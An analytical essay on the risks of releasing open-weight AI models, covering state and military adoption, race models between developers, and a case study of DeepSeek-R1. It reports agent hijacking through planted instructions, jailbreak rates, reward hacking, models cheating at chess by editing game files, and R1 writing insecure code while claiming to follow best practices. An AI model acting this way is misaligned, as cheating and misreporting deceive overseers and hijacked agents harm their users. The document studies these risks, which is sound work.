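A state that downloads an open-weight model still needs computers, data and skilled staff to use it. In May 2025, a Chinese military laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The models were free to download, but McFaul and Bresnick found that the laboratory had to ask for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated investment in computing.

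A state that downloads an open-weight model but cannot train its own depends on a developer's willingness to keep publishing models, and its copy may fall behind newer ones within months.

### What a state could build, buy or steal

To estimate what a release adds, an analyst has to compare what a state can do using the weights to the best it could do without the release. The state might otherwise build a model, buy access to one, or steal the weights of a closed one. Theft is a serious enough possibility that closed developers are investing vast resources in preventing it, according to CNAS (2024), an American think tank. If a state could steal the weights anyway, publishing them mainly saves it the effort.

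| | Best alternative to the release | Main obstacles to using it | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading power | Build a comparable model | Few | Small, unless a rival publishes something better |
| Middle power | Buy access to a foreign closed model, or build a weaker one | Computing power | Large, especially in independence |
| Poor state | Buy limited access, or go without | Computing power, electricity, staff | Potentially large, but often small in practice |

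These categories are rough, and a country may be a leading power in weapons but a middle power in AI. They still help to separate cases that look alike. When the Chinese military adopts a DeepSeek model, for instance, it is using a Chinese company's work, and the government could probably have arranged access by contract if DeepSeek had kept the weights closed. Compared with a closed release, publishing the weights therefore adds little to China's military strength and much more to that of countries without a comparable developer.

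Open-weight releases could have mattered more to the Chinese military in 2023, when many American open models were better than most closed models made elsewhere. A leading power may also value an open model because it can use the model independently of suppliers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

Middle powers probably gain the most from open-weight models. They have engineers who can adapt a model and enough computing power to run it, but few can afford to develop one as capable as the best. DW quotes an estimate by Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Without open weights, such countries would usually have to rely on a foreign service that somebody else can turn off.

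For a poor state, a closed service might be more useful than open weights, because the provider supplies the computers. If a foreign company has to install and maintain the hardware for an open model, the state becomes dependent on that company. Lawfare compares this to Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia needed the network urgently, awarded enormous contracts without competition, and eventually had to split the follow-on work between two Chinese suppliers to recover some bargaining power.

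### Military adoption on record

The best-known case of a foreign army using American weights is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article, describes a June 2024 paper about the model. The paper's six authors included researchers at two institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The six had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B to process intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to extend it to command decisions.

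The researchers' own description is good evidence of use but poor evidence that the army became any stronger. In the paper, they did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone had put the tool into service. They had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta executive called "a drop in the ocean", though she had an interest in playing the matter down. In another paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies.

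Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. That same month, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. The company Scale AI was already fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta then extended the permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. These announcements show who may use Llama but give little evidence of its military effect. One of the projects Kaplan describes is a pilot to speed up routine repairs of army equipment.

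Evidence about DeepSeek comes largely from PLA procurement tenders. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, identifies dozens in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, a small number for a procurement site with about 25,000 new notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed thousands of AI-related documents from three years. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other requests involved controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack".

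The three investigations agree, but they draw on much the same public records, so they do not independently confirm one another. A tender shows what an army wants, which may differ from what it receives. There is some evidence of finished products. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the researchers' claim or establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents.

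Even a working system may not make an army more capable. Experts at a PLA academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous platforms and warned that the company's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. An army that follows such advice may have more accidents. Chinese police are also trying DeepSeek for analysing faces, vehicles and crowds on video, but most of these projects are pilots, and the Jamestown Foundation finds that the police mostly use the model for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

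### National programmes

Outside the United States and China, many governments are building on open models for civilian purposes. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects involve large language models, and 40 of those disclose how they build their models. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both, so more than half depend at least partly on someone else's weights.

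The count does not show how good the resulting models are, or whether the 17 would have saved money by starting from an open one. Some governments have purposes that foreign companies may neglect. Jungco (2026), in *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, reports on a national model for European Portuguese, which has far fewer speakers than Brazilian Portuguese. It would be odd to treat Amália as a threat, although it also adds to what a state can do.

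### The American assessment of 2024 and what has changed

NTIA gave more attention to these effects than Kapoor and colleagues did. It worried that "countries of concern" would use American weights for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms. It also thought open weights could undercut American limits on chip exports, because a country that can download a strong model needs less computing power than one that has to train it.

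NTIA expected American open models to strengthen ties with allies and help the United States set international norms. Developing countries might use fewer models from US rivals if American ones were available. NTIA also thought the internet might fragment, because a country that banned open weights would have to block foreign websites that hosted them.

NTIA wrote that the marginal risk to military and intelligence research "is unknown", and that the trade-off between using American open models and doing research at home depends on the country.

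The strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, as the Atlantic Council notes, so the PLA now has less to gain from American weights. The diplomatic benefits that NTIA hoped for may go to Beijing instead. On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, a day after 29 countries had founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo have since given governments newer American alternatives.

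The order against Anthropic also made American closed models look less dependable. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones.

But the supply of Chinese models may not last. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Beijing has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS interprets as a possible shift away from openness. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist. If both governments tighten their rules,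 middle powers that had counted on new free models will lose the most.

### Proliferation or independence

Some people call this spread "proliferation", a term borrowed from nuclear weapons. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that governments have relied for control on large data centres being expensive and easy to see. It argues that small models and open weights weaken this control and could bring irreversible harm as well as benefits. On this view, each additional state with a capable model is another that other states must watch or persuade.

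Others see the same spread as a way to stop depending on companies in two countries. After the order against Anthropic, French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. But the Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopted Chinese open models uncritically, it would only exchange one dependence for another. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", in which middle powers would combine open models with varied hardware and pool their purchasing power. That would work only if they could agree on common standards.

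People who agreed on all the facts would still disagree about much of this. NTIA lists Chinese military use of American weights as a risk and adoption by South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as a benefit, although the weights give each country the same capability. An American official has good reasons to treat the two differently, but those reasons come from American foreign policy. A Chinese official could use the same estimates to call the first a benefit and the second a risk.

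Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh benefits against risks. When a state adopts a model, it is unclear whether its gain in capability is a benefit or a risk, which must be settled before the two can be weighed. Comparison with a baseline can show that a release gives a particular state a capability it could not otherwise build, buy or steal. But calculating R₁ − R₀ requires an amount of harm for each term.

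Suppose a release lets a small country track aircraft near its border almost as well as its larger neighbour can. The neighbour might abandon a planned attack because it could no longer achieve surprise, or it might attack at once, before the system is ready. The gain in capability is the same in both cases, but expected harm falls in the first and rises in the second. To judge which is more likely, the analyst must forecast the neighbour's response from its aims, its fears and the forces on each side. Even a good forecast does not settle whose security should count. An assessment should therefore report each state's gain in capability separately from any judgement that the gain is harmful, and say whose judgement it is.

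## Competition between developers and risk that builds up over many releases

Rival developers also respond to a release. When a company publishes the weights of a strong model, companies that sell access to a similar model lose part of their advantage, because customers can run the free one themselves. They may cut prices or rush to release a better one. Companies further behind can build on the published weights and avoid much of the cost of training, and some rivals may publish their own weights to keep up. If this pressure leads companies to spend less time on safety, the resulting harm is structural, since nobody intended it and no single company could have prevented it.

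To count these reactions, an analyst has to include them in R₁, the expected harm after the release. Suppose a release adds 3% to some risk and prompts two rivals to open models they would otherwise have kept closed, each adding another 3%. The first company's decision has raised the risk by about 9%. If the rivals were going to publish the same models a month later anyway, the decision has only brought their part of the increase forward by a month.

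### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before anyone was publishing large language models. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. Developers who share all three differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

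Bostrom worries mainly that a leader with close rivals can't slow down without risking its lead. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months. A company that does the work may lose its lead to one that skips it, and the more companies are near the front, the more likely one of them is to skip it. Adopting a safety measure that makes its system run slower, even temporarily, would also put the leader at a disadvantage.

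He also gives several reasons to favour openness. In the near term, more people get useful technology at little cost. Outside researchers can work on safety, and may correct a company's optimism about its own product. A small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. If developers expect to share in those benefits even when they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety. He is less convinced that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same code may share the same flaw.

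Bostrom thinks losing the option to slow down is an important drawback for someone who wants to minimise the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has more reason to welcome a close race, because it makes the benefits more likely to be widely shared. He also thinks openness has smaller drawbacks at an early stage, because ideas published then would probably have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. A developer could therefore start open and close later, but then its early openness is not a credible promise to share its most valuable systems.

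Publishing weights probably intensifies competition between developers less than publishing algorithms would, because most people who download a model lack the computing power to improve on it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed at the time that AI would consist of algorithms, which would let anyone with an open model become a leading laboratory.

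### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of close races between teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

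Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much it dislikes losing to that rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the second team has no reason to overtake it. If the second team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety and e is enmity. To overtake, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff about s − Δ. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

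With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.7 instead, the second team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.14 from standing back. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
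| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

The last two rows show how openness might help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology can build trust and lower enmity. If the losers can use the winner's model, they lose less by coming second. When safety is below its maximum, openness makes this race more dangerous only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than enmity. A company that releases an old model openly but keeps its best one closed probably does little to reduce enmity.

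It also matters which team publishes its weights, because the formula depends only on the gap between the first and second teams. If the leader publishes, that gap may disappear. If the third team publishes, others can catch up with it, but the leader's safety stays the same unless one of them overtakes the second team. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so their direct effect on the leader may be small. But having more teams makes a small gap between the top two more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

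In the model, every team chooses its safety level once and is equally hostile to every other team. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the model can't represent the harm from a second-placed AI system that anyone can download. It has no regulators and no customers who avoid unsafe products, and precautions always slow a team down. The percentages illustrate the direction of an effect but are useless as forecasts.

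*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI as they watch each other. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a constant speed, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the best AI model is beyond that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and can restrain themselves without government intervention when it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome can be stable.

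Two tied firms earn at least as much when both keep to the safe speed as when both race if the effective yearly risk of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β). In this formula, g is the safe speed as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the safe speed is half the top speed, and joint progress at top speed raises profits by about 10% a year, the threshold is a yearly risk of roughly 5%. Meeting this condition may not be enough to keep both firms at the safe speed, because one may still be tempted to race alone.

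The two models differ on whether information about capabilities reduces danger. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Publishing an AI model's weights shows rivals what that model can do, but little about what the company is developing internally.

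A two-player example in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. If unsafe development has less than a 51.5% chance of wiping out a player's winnings, both players develop unsafely. Above 92.1%, both develop safely. Between those thresholds, either outcome is stable. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, open weights could make lagging companies more careful by letting them catch up cheaply, even while putting pressure on the leader.

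### Evidence that rivals react

The clearest example of a matching release is Meta's. On August 10, 2026, Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing that American open models should be the best in the world. He presented the strategy as a challenge to Chinese open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. But Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Nolan suggests the company may have been trying to regain momentum. So Meta might have opened its models even without Chinese competition.

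One release also affected what companies asked of the US government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of frontier American models at a fraction of the cost. The model's release prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight AI.

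An effect on timing is harder to show. Özcan and colleagues describe open and closed models advancing in a "tight loop" in early 2025, with DeepSeek updating R1 shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger closed models. This sequence fits a race, but the companies might have released on the same dates anyway. Closed companies also release close together. Among the 30 frontier versions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the median of Anthropic's 8 came out one week after a rival's frontier release. A frontier model takes longer than a week to build, so if Anthropic was reacting, it was probably choosing when to launch a model it already had.

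Open models are much cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability, which gives customers a reason to switch. But there is little sign that sellers respond by cutting the prices of existing models, since those prices seldom change on OpenRouter. Sellers may instead launch cheaper new models.

The evidence is thinnest on safety testing. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can release a model with minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to open. They also found no public assessment of Llama 4 against Meta's own safety framework. These examples show that a company can skip tests, but not that a rival's open release made it do so. Several open-weight developers have since expanded the risks they cover to include loss of control, which is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. A better test would compare how many days companies spent on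 evaluation, and which tests they dropped, before and after a rival's unexpected release.

### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

Even if competition doesn't lead developers to shorten their tests, it leads to many releases, and assessors who judge each one separately can miss the total increase in risk. Suppose developers release twenty open models in succession, and each raises the existing risk by 3%. Assessors who approve any release that adds less than 5% would approve all twenty, although together the releases raise the risk by about 81% (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). After another twenty such releases, the risk would be more than three times its original level.

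An assessor who compared every model with the situation before the first release, and allowed a total increase of 25%, would stop at the eighth. This caps the total increase, but if the twenty models come from twenty companies, it gives each company a reason to publish before the others use up the allowance.

A baseline taken from closed models also moves. Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to how close an open model is to the closed frontier. A model that would have needed the fullest evaluation in spring might therefore need much less by autumn, even with unchanged abilities, because closed models had improved.

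The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions of risk lead people to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning in the 2026 edition and note that it applies even if each release's marginal risk appears acceptable.

Neither edition estimates how fast the risk is growing in practice, and the increases need not stay at 3%. If later models mostly repeat what earlier ones can do, each may add less than the last. If the first increase were 3 percentage points and each later one were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed 6 points. But a model with a new dangerous ability could add far more than 3% at once.

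Defences may improve as well. If better defences cut the risk by 1% after each of the twenty releases, the total increase falls from 81% to about 48%. If they cut it by 3% each time, the risk ends up slightly below where it began. But defences often take a fixed amount of time to build, so they improve less between releases when releases come faster.

Bengio and colleagues describe defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and restoring computers from offline backups. They find these efforts uneven and largely untested, and consider the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI uncertain. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says attackers may have the advantage in fields such as biology, where they might quickly turn widely available materials into a dangerous virus while defenders would need years to respond.

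Better defences also don't prove that a release was harmless. If banks improve their fraud filters, fraud might fall even though open models kept it higher than it would otherwise have been. An assessor should credit a release only with the defensive work that it made possible.

### What proposals to pace AI would do to open weights

Slower AI development would give defenders more time. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counts 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had signed the letter defending open weights. The two positions are compatible if pacing applies only to the most advanced development.

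Amodei went further in September and advocated developing AI capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

Anthropic's preferred version would not restrict most open-weight developers. In a post archived by The Code, a writer speaking for the company says this version would slow only the very best models, not those catching up. The writer argues that this would hurt the leading companies' business and help challengers, including open-weight ones.

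In his July statement, Amodei also opposes a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Under such a rule, the tests would establish whether an open model poses added danger. He also wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. It works on closed models too, so keeping weights secret does not guarantee a lead.

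An exemption for developers who are catching up limits how long a pause can last. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December. If closed companies stopped and Moonshot continued at its present speed, it would catch up in about three months, well before the end of Bostrom's hypothetical six months of safety work. This need not be a failure in the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, where the follower catches up and both firms then pause as long as they are not too far ahead of safety. But the follower has to take part. According to a critique from Fudan University in Shanghai, both the United States and China must participate, and Amodei says that testing would also have to be global to be effective.

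The Fudan critique also argues that Anthropic's focus on safety strengthens its market position. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Exempting challengers partly addresses this objection, but they are the developers most likely to end the pause.

### Closed competition and concentrated power

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed companies race anyway. Anthropic's median gap of one week is far shorter than the months separating the best open models from the closed frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team formula, the closed rival in second place limits the leader's caution, so a ban on open weights might leave the leading companies as close together as before.

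A ban would also leave fewer organisations in control of the technology. Bostrom quotes Musk's argument, made when OpenAI was founded, that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have "AI superpower". Zuckerberg made a similar case in August 2026. Alexander is neutral on open weights, but thinks they could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because only an open model can truly belong to its user. The Anthropic post archived by The Code argues that AI inherently concentrates power, with or without regulation.

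If that is right, keeping a model closed causes structural harm of its own. An analyst who uses a closed release as the baseline should include this harm in R₀, and the marginal risk of opening the weights could be negative for this kind of harm.

It is unclear how much open weights spread power. Bostrom expects shared algorithms to make computing power more important, which would favour existing governments and wealthy companies. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists the effect of open releases on competition and market concentration as a key evidence gap. It also notes that companies releasing open models often see their frameworks become industry standards, as was happening with Llama. Thousands of firms might therefore run their own copies of a model while its developer gained more influence over what they build.

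## DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

DeepSeek-R1 is a good test case for the marginal-risk method. Investors, governments and rival developers reacted to it within days, and researchers have since tested it for problems other than misuse. An analyst can assess it using what people knew when it came out in January 2025, and again using what they have learned since.

### What DeepSeek published

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company said R1 performed as well as OpenAI's closed o1. R1's MIT licence lets anyone modify it and sell products built on it. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also published six smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. It made them by training versions of Qwen and Llama on examples prepared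 with R1.

People could use R1 for free on DeepSeek's website or app without downloading its weights. Developers could use it through DeepSeek's API for $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

The original January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper released with the weights, contained very little about safety and reported no safety tests. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek had rewarded the model for harmless answers. As a side effect, R1 refused some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, which lowered its score.

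DeepSeek filled part of this gap when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. The expanded paper includes a safety report, for which the researchers asked several models 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and similar subjects. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
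|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's risk controls | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The risk controls are separate software that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The software checks each conversation against a list of keywords, sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review, and withdraws answers that break the rules. It is not released with the weights, although DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3 and advised other companies to build similar controls.

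The first two rows of the table come close to the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, between an open release and a closed release of the same model. The gap is very large under jailbreaks, though the service's low figure comes mainly from refusing 87.3% of the prompts. The figures were published eight months after the weights. They measure what R1 writes in reply to a question, so they are evidence about misuse but provide little evidence about agents or hidden tendencies.

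### The assessment in January 2025

An analyst working that month would have found the misuse part fairly routine, because the threats and defences were the same as for earlier models and the first evidence came quickly. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reports findings that outside testers had published by January 31. The security company Palo Alto Networks got DeepSeek's models to help with phishing and data theft, and Enkrypt AI found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write malware and other insecure code. But o1 was a closed model, so an analyst still had little evidence of what R1 added to the open models already in circulation, including DeepSeek's own V3 from December.

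The security company Wiz discovered that DeepSeek had accidentally left a database open to the internet, exposing chat histories and secret keys. The leak came from DeepSeek's own service. Firms that ran R1 on their own servers had nothing in the database, so publishing the weights reduced the risk from this kind of accident.

For accidents with agents, the analyst could have listed the ways an agent might fail and the precautions that firms take. But there were no figures on how often R1 failed, and nobody could know how many people would run it. The paper reported that R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, the skill of issuing commands to other software, which was a reason to expect few such accidents at first. But DeepSeek's next version, released in May, was better at it.

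The paper also contained a clue about misalignment. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. It avoided using a neural network as the judge because its researchers feared reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the judge. In an example from the later version of the paper, the judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. In January an analyst could have named reward hacking as a threat, but would have had no tests of how R1 behaved when it could cheat.

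| Kind of risk | Steps an analyst could complete in January 2025 | Main obstacle to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a first attempt at 4 and 5 | Few comparisons with other open models |
| Accidents | 1, 3 and 6 | No failure rates and no count of agents |
| Misalignment | 6, and 1 only in general terms | Nobody had tested for it |
| Spread to states | 1 for attacks by states | No agreement on whether a state's gain is a harm |
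| Competition | 1 and 6 | No way to predict how strongly rivals would react |

The sixth step, writing down uncertainties and assumptions, was possible for almost everything. It would also have been the most useful part of the assessment, because it would have shown researchers what to test next.

### Agents that follow planted instructions

The most detailed evidence on accidents comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, summarises tests of three DeepSeek models: the original R1, the May update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4.

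Some of the tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page. An agent that reads the instruction while doing a legitimate task may follow it. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

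*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of the attacks, "DeepSeek R1" tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. It is unclear whether that name refers to the original R1 or R1-0528.

| Result | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
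| Following planted instructions | R1-0528 | 12 times as likely | Frontier models |
| Trying to send out two-factor codes | "R1", version unclear | 37% | 4% |
| Answering malicious requests after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% |
| Solving the hacking exercises in Cybench | V3.1 | 40% | 74% (GPT-5) |

The best-known result, the factor of 12, is therefore for R1-0528, not the original model released in January. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, which suggests that the original did no better, but the summary gives no separate figure for the original.

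A hijacking is technically misuse, because the attacker intends the harm. But the attacker does not need R1, because the victim runs the model. It therefore does not matter whether the attacker already has an equally good tool, and an analyst has to look at the number of agents and their failure rates, as with accidents. Suppose 1,000 planted requests for login codes reach agents that firms run on R1. At Ticong's rates, about 370 of the agents would try to comply, compared with 40 if they ran on American models. R1 would add about 330 attempts if the firms would otherwise have used American models, none if they would have used an equally vulnerable open model, and all 370 if they would not have used agents.

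CAISI measured the rate but not what firms would have done without R1. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025, but downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are running.

Openness is also a doubtful explanation for the gap. American developers may have done more to train their models against these attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a public competition from March 2026, attackers elicited every behaviour they tried at least once from both Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, but only 13 of 37 behaviours from Claude Opus 4.5. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) found that attacks on the resources OpenClaw agents use succeeded more often with the closed GPT-5.5 (89.6%) than with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro (84.1%). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than the other Chinese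 open models it had tested.

The results also depend on which attacks testers use. CAISI describes an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, until testers designed new attacks specifically for it. A model that does well on familiar tests may therefore be less secure than it looks. The American government also had an interest in the DeepSeek evaluation's result. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Sceptics can at least download DeepSeek's weights and repeat its half of the comparison.

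Openness did affect updates. In May, DeepSeek switched its own service to R1-0528, while people with their own copy of R1 had to download the new version.

### Cheating at chess

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published direct evidence of misaligned behaviour a month after R1's release. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told several models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could cheat, for example by overwriting the file that recorded the pieces' positions.

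OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and won by cheating in 6%. R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, cheated only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

The study shows that R1 would sometimes break the evident rules of a task without anyone suggesting it. One plausible cause is training that rewards a model for a correct result however it gets there. But R1 was told to win, and nothing in the instruction ruled out editing files. A model that has seen many hacking puzzles might reasonably mistake an unbeatable opponent and an open command line for another such puzzle. A differently worded instruction could change the rate of cheating a lot, so the study's 11% is a poor estimate of how often R1 would cheat at office work.

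CAISI later looked for cheating in another setting, searching its records of the Cybench exercises for cases in which a model had found the solution online instead of working it out. It found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for R1 or R1-0528. The R1 models may have been less skilled at searching the web rather than more honest.

Closed models cheated more than R1 in both studies. The chess result is therefore good evidence that reasoning models can be misaligned, but it gives no reason to think open models are worse than closed ones.

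### Political words and insecure code

Ten months after R1's release, the security company CrowdStrike reported a stranger tendency in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave R1 fifty programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, and another language model graded the security of the code. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and compared with those grades, the model was 91% accurate in judging which code was vulnerable.

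When the prompt included no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. This comparison makes R1 look much better than Enkrypt AI's comparison with o1 does. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In one case, R1 wrote payment-handling code for a Tibetan financial institution, left secret values in plain view, and told the user it had followed PayPal's best practices.

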